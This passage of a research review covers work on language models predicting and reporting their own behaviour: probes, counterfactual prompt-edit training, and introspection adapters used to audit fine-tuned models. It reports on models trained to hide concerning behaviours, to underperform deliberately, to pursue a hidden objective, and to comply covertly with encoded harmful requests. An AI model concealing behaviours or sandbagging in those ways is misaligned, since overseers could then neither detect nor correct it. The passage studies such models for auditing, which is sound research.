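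However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths questions. A probe could therefore predict Llama's success quite well by detecting whether Gemma would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Among these questions, each model's own activity predicted its correctness better than another model's activity did on all three factual datasets. In maths, a model's own activity gave no advantage, and on one dataset the other models' activity was often the better predictor.

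A plausible reason is that remembering a fact depends on what a particular model learned, whereas any capable reader can judge how hard a maths problem is. The advantage on facts also grew in later layers, as expected if it came from memory retrieval.

The effect is small. In a version of the comparison that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage on facts was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC in 11 of 12 cases and absent in the other. Even these figures overstate its practical value, because the questions were chosen to be ones on which the models disagree. An outside probe that has learned to use Gemma's success as a sign of Llama's gets such questions wrong, which accounts for part of the gap. On ordinary questions, the gap mostly disappears.

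Kadavath and colleagues tested two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and found that each gave a higher average estimate that it knew the answer on trivia questions that only it answered correctly than on those that only the other did. For the first model, the averages were 46 and 41 per cent. In an early form of cross-prediction, they also trained each model to predict whether the other would answer correctly. The second model predicted its own success better than the first model could (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the first had no advantage in predicting its own.

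### What breaks probes on new data

Probes can learn cues that happen to accompany correct answers in one dataset, such as short answers. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that label was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a right and a wrong label, so answer length no longer helped the probe. On Gemma-2-2B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on the trivia questions used in training, against 0.77 for an ordinary probe, and 0.74 against 0.65 on a new dataset. It outperformed the ordinary probe in five of six such transfers across three small models. The two probes also read the network at different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

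That result is evidence against the idea that networks contain no general signal of correctness. But these probes assessed answers that had already been written. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case of predicting errors before Gemma-3-4B had written anything. Moving a probe from one set of medical questions to another lowered its average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56, and moving between sets of reading questions lowered it from 0.76 to 0.71.

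Part of the problem was that the probes used so many numbers that they could fit chance patterns in their training data. When Jafar and colleagues trained probes on eight medical datasets and tested them on a ninth, using all 2,560 numbers in the chosen layer gave an average AUROC of 0.63. Using only the 250 that seemed most informative raised it to 0.69, but 250 chosen at random did almost as well, at 0.68.

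Only 10.7 per cent of those 250 apparently informative numbers were related to correctness in the same direction in all eight training sets. For the rest, a high value went with mistakes in some sets and with correct answers in others. Selecting numbers with a consistent direction didn't reliably beat choosing at random, so these reversals can't be the whole explanation.

A probe may also detect that a problem is hard rather than that the model has made a mistake. Campos and colleagues found that, when the programming language changed, much of their predictors' success came from recognising problems on which the model's judgement was generally unreliable. When they compared judgements about different programs for the same problem, the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of only about 0.62. Such a probe could help decide which problems need checking, but would help little in choosing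 between two solutions to the same problem.

A change in format alone can make a probe fail, even when its target is simpler than correctness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to detect misuse in short inputs failed on long ones. Jafar and colleagues found even worse results when they changed the kind of task. Their probes transferred between medical questions and reading questions with an average AUROC of 0.50 in one direction and 0.49 in the other, no better than chance.

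## Training on the effects of changes to the prompt

In counterfactual prediction, a model is given a conversation that includes its own response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and must predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. Training on this task has generalised to unfamiliar cases better than most other self-prediction training. The task is easier in one respect, because the model already has its original response and only has to predict the effect of the edit.

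The idea comes from a way of testing explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) judged a model's explanation by whether it lets people work out the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

Without training, models are poor at predicting what would change their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to edit an input so that their decision would flip. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With only 1,920 possible combinations, the researchers could record the model's decision on every one. When they asked for any edit that would flip the decision, 97 per cent of the edits worked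 on average, but most were much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest edit that would flip it, the models usually changed too little, and only 36 per cent of the edits worked.

Large edits can succeed without any self-knowledge. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to propose a house that it would value at over $1.5 million, and 46 per cent of the time it chose the largest one allowed. In a separate test, o3 compared the sizes of edits perfectly, so difficulty with measuring them can't explain the failures. Models may fail because they don't try to predict themselves. In 30 examples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own decision, and it often treated the task as being about some other model. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. These models are now far behind the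 best, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at this task, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

### Planted hints

Most training on the effects of prompt changes has used planted hints, as *Introspective Coupling* did. A typical hint in a multiple-choice question is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to reveal a hint's influence in their written reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to describe the hint's influence correctly, and the new version becomes a training example. The final prediction is therefore the second model's, not a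 self-prediction. Its score is

√(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)),

where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model detects. A predictor that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, raised this score by about 35 percentage points on general exam questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The skill also carried over to new hints and subjects. After training on hinted general exam questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 25 to 72 per cent on medical ones. Hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, were an exception. Even when Hase and Potts trained a model on these hints, it fitted the training examples perfectly but its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57 per cent.

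They also tried more varied changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. For these changes, training raised the second model's accuracy by only about 2 points, and it didn't help on general exam questions. On two of the other four datasets, accuracy rose because the first model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative.

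Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast between 35 and 2 points as evidence that results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general. The figures suggest that the general task is much harder to learn, but they don't measure transfer, because Hase and Potts trained separately for the two tasks and scored them differently. Hase and Potts also report that they saw no transfer between the tasks.

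The first model writes its reasoning without being told which change the second model will have to consider. When Hase and Potts put the hint in the altered question instead of the original, the first model had to pick which of several hints to discuss, and reasoning about the wrong one was useless. Naming the edit in the question avoids this problem.

### Finding behaviours and their causes

Karvonen and colleagues wanted training data with more varied causes than hints. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviours and experiments on them automatically:

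1. It runs the model being studied many times on each prompt, mostly taken from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the system runs the model again, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
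4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

The effect of an edit is |R(x′) − R(x)|, where R(x) is the share of responses to prompt x that show the behaviour and x′ is the edited prompt. The model has to judge the claim that this effect is at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured effect is 50 points or more and false if it is 15 or less. They discard cases in between.

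To explain Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the random-number function with parameters "max" and "min", the investigator tried many edits besides renaming both parameters. Applying the thresholds to some of them gives:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error (%) | Effect (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3 | 83 | True |
| Rename only "max" | 17 | 70 | True |
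| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57 | 30 | Discarded |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43 | 43 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73 | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93 | 7 | False |

The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit worth testing. But discarding the middle range makes the test easier. Asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate, and a useful forecast would also have to cover such cases.

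The gap between the thresholds protects the labels from noise. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points with the 30 responses per prompt used for testing, and up to 22 with the 10 used for training data, so the training labels are less reliable.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Half of the claims were true. Each question followed the model's own response and included the original rate of the behaviour, so these models, unlike Blandfort and Pawar's, didn't have to predict that rate. Claude Opus carried out the investigations used to train the smaller model. That model might therefore have learned from Opus's greater ability rather than from its own behaviour, so the researchers had the larger model investigate itself.

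### Transfer to other prompts and to hints

The first test used claims from new investigations. Some involved the same mix of conversations as the training data. Others involved PETRI, a tool in which one model plays the user and supplies tool results in long scenarios designed to reveal another model's misbehaviour. Both trained models improved substantially on both sources. On every set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without special training.

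This is a broader kind of transfer than *Looking Inward* found, because each CHIVE investigation defines its own behaviour property.

Still, the two sources share a pipeline and a question format. A model could learn which kinds of proposed edit usually matter in CHIVE investigations, which would also help with PETRI. That explanation works less well for the larger model, because it proposed the edits in its own training data, while Claude Opus 4.6 proposed those in the test. Training a model on the claims alone, without the transcripts, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning these patterns.

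The tests with hints were further from the training, which hadn't targeted hints. In one version, a user describes a personal conflict and gives an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question contains a hint. The model had followed the hint in every case, and in half of them it would have answered differently without the hint, so guessing whether the hint changed the answer would be right 50 per cent of the time.

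| Model and type of hint | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) | Accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias towards one answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in nearly every case that removing the hint would change its answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the same untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time when asked a similar question in a different format. Its default answer seems to depend on the wording of the question.

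Qwen3.5-397B had the opposite bias, and training only partly corrected it. When the user's opinion had decided its answer, it correctly identified this only 11 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues note that its AUROC was much better than its accuracy suggests. It could often distinguish which cases were more likely to involve a change, but its threshold for answering "yes" was too high. Kadavath and colleagues' model had a similar problem with arithmetic.

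Opus's lead on exam hints may also exaggerate its understanding of the other models. The hints sometimes pointed to the correct option, which a capable model would probably have chosen anyway. Opus could therefore get many cases right just by knowing the exam answers.

### Generalisation without privileged access

On new claims from ordinary conversations, the trained model's AUROC minus that of Opus 4.8 was −0.001 for Qwen3-8B (interval −0.021 to 0.020) and +0.013 for Qwen3.5-397B (interval −0.009 to 0.035). Training therefore made the models about as good as a strong outside reader, but not clearly better. Public models stronger than Opus 4.8 now exist and might read the transcripts better.

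A model that predicts its own behaviour only as well as an outside reader does could still have privileged access, because a weaker model might make up for poorer reading with information about itself. Cross-prediction tests for privileged access more directly. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

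Self-prediction can therefore generalise to unfamiliar prompts without detectable privileged access, so generalisation is weaker evidence of introspection. A likely explanation is that training teaches a model which features of a prompt tend to matter, and the transcript provides the details. Another model can learn and use the same information.

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment with hints, using the same two families of model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to say whether Qwen's answer to an exam question would change without a hint, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, and Llama 58.1 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their results differ from Li's. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models learning from more varied data need more examples before it appears.

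The difference between the tasks may also matter. Qwen can answer Li and colleagues' question by solving the exam problem twice, once with the hint and once without. The same shortcut may explain the results in *Looking Inward*, and it gives Qwen an advantage over Llama, which often chooses different options. It does not work for most CHIVE claims, which are about how often some oddity appears in long responses. Running Karvonen and colleagues' cross-prediction test on exam hints would help distinguish this explanation from theirs.

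Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions on the claims were no better. This makes sense if the model relies on the transcript and general patterns rather than on its own computation. The penalty could still be useful because it would let a developer add this training to a finished model without changing its behaviour much.

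### Behaviours left out of the test

Some behaviours change for no apparent reason. For example, a small change to a prompt might turn a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna. Karvonen and colleagues didn't expect anyone to predict such changes, so they applied three filters to the test claims:

- A model rated how concrete the proposed cause was, from 1 to 4, and they kept claims that scored at least 3.
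- An agent carried out each edit again from its description, and they kept claims whose results it could reproduce.
- A model flagged edits that changed several things at once, and they removed these.

For Qwen3-8B, the first filter and balancing the true and false claims together reduced 4,041 claims to 1,870. The other two filters reduced them to 1,497. Scores on these claims don't measure how well a model predicts its behaviour in general, because the filters removed many of the cases that seemed least predictable.

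However, the filters don't explain the success of the training. On the full set, the trained models were slightly better than Opus 4.8, by 0.015 AUROC for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for Qwen3.5-397B. Their lead was clearest on claims with vague causes, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 against 0.822 for Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.852 against 0.811. Having learned a model's habits may help more when the transcript contains no clear reason for its behaviour. But since Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage in cross-prediction, a different model with the same training might do just as well.

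Even without the filters, rare behaviours are excluded, because CHIVE only investigates behaviour that appears in at least 30 per cent of responses. An edit that eliminates a behaviour occurring at that rate has an effect of only 30 points, which is too small for a claim about it to count as true. The method therefore hasn't been tried on one-in-a-million failures, where self-prediction would be most useful.

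*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE data for a harder task. The model predicts the rate of a behaviour after an edit instead of judging whether it has changed a lot, so the task also covers moderate effects. In the training data, the correct answer is 0 per cent for 1,608 of 4,520 questions. Always guessing 0 would therefore be exactly right 36 per cent of the time, and any score on this task should be compared with that baseline.

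### Asking for the cause

Someone who asks a counterfactual question has already thought of a possible cause. It would be more useful if a model could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal such causes. In one investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

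Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to write full explanations, using the investigator's reports as examples. They then asked the models to explain their answers to questions with hints. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the hint as a reason when the hint had changed the answer, and didn't otherwise. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for Opus 4.8. The smaller model didn't improve. It learned to mention the hint, but not to recognise when the hint had changed its answer. When the hint was the user's opinion, the model gave it as a reason for 84 per cent of the answers it had changed and 82 per cent of those it hadn't.

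On new CHIVE investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse. The trained models named specific edits with confidence and were often wrong. Believing them did more harm to strong models, which could already make good predictions from the transcript.

Explanation training has worked better in a narrower setting. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to explain when it would refuse a request, then tested whether the explanations helped another model predict the first model's refusals. Before training, the explanations made those predictions slightly worse, with a gain of −0.09, where 1 is the largest possible improvement. After training, the gain was 0.81. An explanation has far fewer ways to go wrong here than in a CHIVE investigation, because there is only one type of decision, with two possible outcomes.

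### Reading the network's activity

If a network's internal activity contains useful information that the transcript lacks, an outside model might be able to use it even if the network can't report it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the activity of Gemma-3-27B. The first, an activation oracle, is a model that answers questions about another network's activity. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes the activity in words. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into features, each with a short label. Opus could use a tool up to five times before judging each claim.

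None of the tools helped. Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the cause in only three. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to judge, wrongly, that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without those descriptions, it had judged the claim correctly.

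This result doesn't show that the network lacks the information, because the tools may have failed to find it. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of these behaviours are simpler than those developers usually investigate with such tools, such as writing code to fool a grader, and that the more complex behaviours may have clearer internal representations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and checking them where possible by changing the prompt or the network's activity.

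## Training across many fine-tuned versions of a model

In most of the training described so far, the questions varied but the model stayed the same, apart from drift. Such training can't easily teach how the right answer depends on a model's weights, because nearly every example comes from one set of weights. An alternative is to ask the same question of many versions of a model that behave differently. Neither the question nor general knowledge of how AI assistants behave then indicates the right answer. Because the versions differ only in their weights, each has to use what is different about its own weights to answer correctly.

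### One adapter for many versions

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tested this idea on small Qwen and Gemma models. They made 4,760 versions of a model M, each with a habit of bringing up a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a particular code. To make version i, they trained a LoRA adapter Δᵢ, a small correction added to M's frozen weights. They then trained one more adapter, A, to make any version name its own topic when asked. The training minimised

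L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)],

where x is the question, y is the correct description of version i's behaviour, and ⊕ means adding an adapter. Only A changes during this training. That makes behavioural drift less of a problem, because removing A restores the version that the report describes.

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of the versions and tested it on the other 100, which had new topics. A grading model rated each answer against the true topic on a five-point scale. Versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The average stayed above 4.5 when an invisible character triggered the habit instead of the code.

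The adapter failed on a new kind of behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to state the headline of the news event that a version had learned to write about. It scored 4.22 on new events but only 1.22 on the versions with hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news versions. The two low scores were close to those without any adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute the failures to the small size and uniformity of their training data.

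### A broader range of behaviours

*Introspection Adapters*, released in April 2026, applies the same loss to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a more varied training set. The set has 682 fine-tuned versions of the model in eight categories, including harmless quirks, crude rules for making choices, harmful characters and deliberate underperformance. Most tests used an adapter trained on six or seven of these categories.

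An adapter trained only with this loss often describes behaviours that a version doesn't have. The researchers therefore added a second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers:

1. They leave 10 per cent of the behaviours out of the first stage.
2. The adapter produces descriptions of those behaviours, and a grading model scores each from 1 to 10 for accuracy.
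3. They pair descriptions that score at least 7 with ones that score at least 2 points lower. They also pair the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.
4. They train the adapter to favour the better description in each pair.

The standard DPO loss for a pair is

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse descriptions, p is the probability under the adapter being trained, and p₀ is the probability under the adapter from the first stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the adapter stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the better description gains probability relative to the worse one, so the adapter learns from plausible mistakes as well as from correct answers. Adding this stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

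The main tests used models from earlier work on auditing, which differed from the training versions in both their behaviour and how they had acquired it. AuditBench has 56 models, each of which has one of 14 concerning behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigates each model using a tool and makes ten guesses at the behaviour, succeeding if any is right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best method and 44 per cent for the best method that reads the network's internal activity. The adapter did transfer to unfamiliar models, though its lead was modest.

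Another test used a model with 52 habits that all served one hidden objective. Over 100 questions, the model named 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never named the objective. The objective would have been more useful for predicting behaviour, because it could indicate what the model would do in situations that none of the 52 habits cover.

### False reports

The researchers also tried an adapter on two models that deliberately underperform, which ten detection methods in an earlier study had failed to identify reliably. About 33 per cent of the models' responses mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance, against 15.8 per cent for comparable models without that behaviour, so one such response only roughly doubles the odds that a model is underperforming. The details in these responses were usually wrong because they came from the adapter's training examples.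 The researchers had no harmless models of this size as a control.

More generally, the adapters tend to report behaviours from their training set when a model has none of them. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured this on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The hit rate ranged from 100 per cent for some versions to 0 for another. Across the eight versions, 59 per cent of the answers named a distinctive behaviour that the version didn't have.

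Even the two scores of 100 per cent are less impressive than they look, because the default settings of the adapter's published training script would have put both versions in its training set. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained one of these behaviours into a new version with the original LoRA settings, the hit rate was still 100 per cent, but with a higher-rank LoRA and the same training data it fell to 10 per cent. The adapter seems to have learned to recognise the behaviour only when a particular kind of fine-tuning produces it. Goel's adapter was less affected by changes of rank, so this may not be a weakness of the whole approach.

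Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each version, using that version's fine-tuning data. It raised the average hit rate from 39 to 66 per cent and halved the share of false reports, to 29 per cent. But it avoids the problem of generalising to new versions, and only someone who has that data can use it.

### Behaviours nobody meant to add

People who want to predict a model's behaviour mostly want to know what the finished model ordinarily does, rather than whether it has a habit that someone has just added. *Introspection Adapters* includes an experiment that comes closer to this. The researchers started with a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour, made all their training versions from it, and never trained the adapter to report that behaviour. With the adapter applied, the original model reported the behaviour in 8 per cent of responses in one case and 10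 per cent in another. When the researchers instead added the same two behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22 and 26 per cent. Without an adapter, the rate was 0.

A plausible reason for the drop is that the training rewards an adapter for finding differences between versions, not behaviours they all share. Even these "pre-existing" behaviours came from deliberate fine-tuning, so habits a model acquired gradually in pretraining could be harder still to report.

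Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used more realistic conditions in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that people had fine-tuned, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety, and posted online. They gave these versions and the original models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a grading model scored how far each response complied. The adapter had to say whether a version had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The correct answers came from the measured behaviour rather than from what someone had tried to teach the model.

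Yoshida and colleagues also designed a new adapter. In each layer, the original weights compute an output h, and the fine-tuning adds a change Δh. An ordinary reporting adapter receives only the layer's input, while the new one receives h and Δh separately. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two model families and includes a probe for comparison. The baseline always gives the most common answer in the training data.

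| Left out of training | Baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Ordinary adapter (%) | New adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 59 | 59 | 62 | 67 |
| Categories | 44 | 65 | 62 | 64 |
| Both | 50 | 46 | 45 | 54 |

The results for new categories look strong, but the adapters had already trained on the same versions in other categories. If a version that complies with more requests about weapons also tends to comply with more requests about fraud, an adapter that had learned the version was riskier could often predict its behaviour in a new category from that alone. When both the version and the category were new, the ordinary adapter did worse than the baseline. The new adapter beat the baseline by 8 points on Qwen but by only 1 on Gemma. The test was also small, with roughly 21 versions and four categories.

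### Reporting preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, varied the behaviour within a single model instead, in the experiment on preferences that Singh and colleagues describe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character valued an option o at

U(o) = Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where oᵢ is the option's score on one of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and ωᵢ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher value. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

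The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models were asked how much weight they gave each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to state the weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

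The models' improvement in reporting preferences they already had, described earlier, is a better kind of transfer than Goel's adapters achieved, because it involved new characters making new kinds of choice. But common sense could have helped the models. Their ideas about which cereal a character from *Les Misérables* would like are probably not unusual, so another model might have guessed them too. Plunkett and colleagues also tested only choices between options with several attributes. As Singh and colleagues point out, even the reports of random weights could come from a stored fact about the preferences rather than from monitoring the decision.

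Preferences of this kind do allow someone to predict what a model will do in a new case, because the weights determine the choice between any two options. Suppose that the model always follows its weights and that the differences between options are random. If the reported and actual weights have a correlation of ρ, the reported weights predict the right choice with a probability of roughly

1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

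For both models, the calculated accuracy is about two-thirds before the training in reporting and 77 per cent after it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the reports are useful for predicting choices but far from reliable. The method is also hard to extend, because the calculation needs a formula that predicts an action from the disposition, and nobody has one for most behaviour.

### Scale and diversity

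Larger models benefit more from a reporting adapter. *Introspection Adapters* compared Qwen3 models of three sizes, all given the same training without the second stage. On new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10 per cent at every size. The researchers consider scale the most important of their improvements on Goel's method, although this comparison doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

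Training Qwen3-14B on seven categories instead of one raised the share of correct reports from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent on new behaviours from the training categories. The low starting figure suggests that the test covered all the categories each time. If so, much of the gain came from training on more of the categories in the test. On AuditBench, the share rose only from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10.0 per cent with five, and then levelled off.

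The choice of categories also mattered. Adding harmless characters to the training of Llama 70B lowered the average rate of correct reports on the more harmful AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. If so, the adapter learns which answers are common as well as how to read a model's weights. Using only 40 per cent of the behaviours in each category did not lower performance on AuditBench. New kinds of behaviour therefore seem more useful than further examples of the same kind.

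Atkinson and colleagues repeated Plunkett's first experiment on Qwen3 models, training them on choices alone. Models of every size learned the preferences, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to describe them correctly. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. In another training run of the largest model, its choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82 after 1,000 steps, while its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore behave consistently long before it can describe that behaviour, and good performance on a task is little evidence of the quality of its reports.

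Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to identify accurate reporters without checking their reports. They measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Such a test would be useful for prompts on which nobody can run the model. But they had built all the accurate models from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so part of the difference may come from the starting point. All the models in these experiments are much less capable than the best models of December 2026, and larger models may give better reports.

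### Explaining internal computations

Li and colleagues, who ran the exam-hint experiment in the previous section, also trained models to describe their own internal activity. In one task, a model had to say what kind of text, such as names of cities, activates a given direction in the network. The training used features from a sparse autoencoder. The tests used new features and two kinds of input absent from training: the network's complete activity at one token, and the difference in activity between two similar prompts. To score a description, the researchers had another model predict the activity from it, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

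| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Complete activity | Differences in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| None (description of the most similar training feature) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Llama's advantage over Qwen was small on new features and large on unfamiliar kinds of input. This fits the idea that a model's access to its own workings holds up better under a change of distribution than learned patterns do. But an earlier release, Llama 3 8B, did just as well, so the advantage depended on similar internal activity rather than on being the same model. This supports Song and colleagues' objection about self-prediction, at least for this task.

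In another task, the model had to predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity. Qwen3-8B was right about itself 64.0 per cent of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 54.1 per cent of the time. This task is closer to predicting behaviour, although no user could make such a change. In all these experiments, the correct answers describe the model as it was before the training. *Introspective Coupling* later examined whether such explanations remain accurate when the model changes.

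### From a disposition to a prediction

With most of the adapters, the model reports a disposition, such as "I add invented times to my answers". Such a report can predict the response to a particular prompt only if it also specifies when the behaviour occurs and how often. Suppose a model adds an invented time to 10 per cent of its responses. The report is true, but someone who used it to predict an invented time in every response would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

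The scoring often ignores these details. Under the grading instructions in *Introspection Adapters*, a model that writes very long answers is marked correct if it reports "I have issues with response length", even though a reader couldn't tell from that whether its next answer will be too long or too short.

Reports are least accurate about when a behaviour occurs. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the three-digit code that triggered each version's hidden behaviour, and it failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. *Introspection Adapters* describes nine models that had covertly learned to comply with harmful requests in encoded form. The adapter revealed the compliance in seven of them but never mentioned the encoding. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that both their own adapters and the earlier one often named the right behaviour but gave a false condition for when it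 occurs.

However, naming the condition may be harder than predicting the behaviour, because the model has to search all possible prompts for one that triggers it. Goel and colleagues compare this to finding the password that a program accepts, which can be very difficult even for someone who can read the program. A self-prediction question already contains the prompt, so the model only has to work out its response. A model that can't name its trigger code might still recognise it in a question.

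A general description can also be more useful than a list of past cases. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's versions had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and under some instructions it also answered other questions falsely. A grading model judged that 420 of this version's 500 reports described a general tendency to say false things, which would have warned a user about the other questions. Independent raters agreed with only about 30 per cent of such judgements, so the true number is probably much smaller.

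One experiment in *Introspection Adapters* moves towards self-prediction by adding training questions about how the model behaves on a specific prompt. It also added yes-or-no questions about whether the model has a given behaviour, which the adapter answered with over 90 per cent accuracy. But recognising a behaviour that someone else has described is easier than predicting when it will appear. A more direct test would give each new version a set of prompts, only some of which set off its habit, and ask what it would do on each. Comparing the answers with its actual behaviour would show whether the adapter had learned to predict when the habit appears as well as to identify it.

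## What no training method can guarantee

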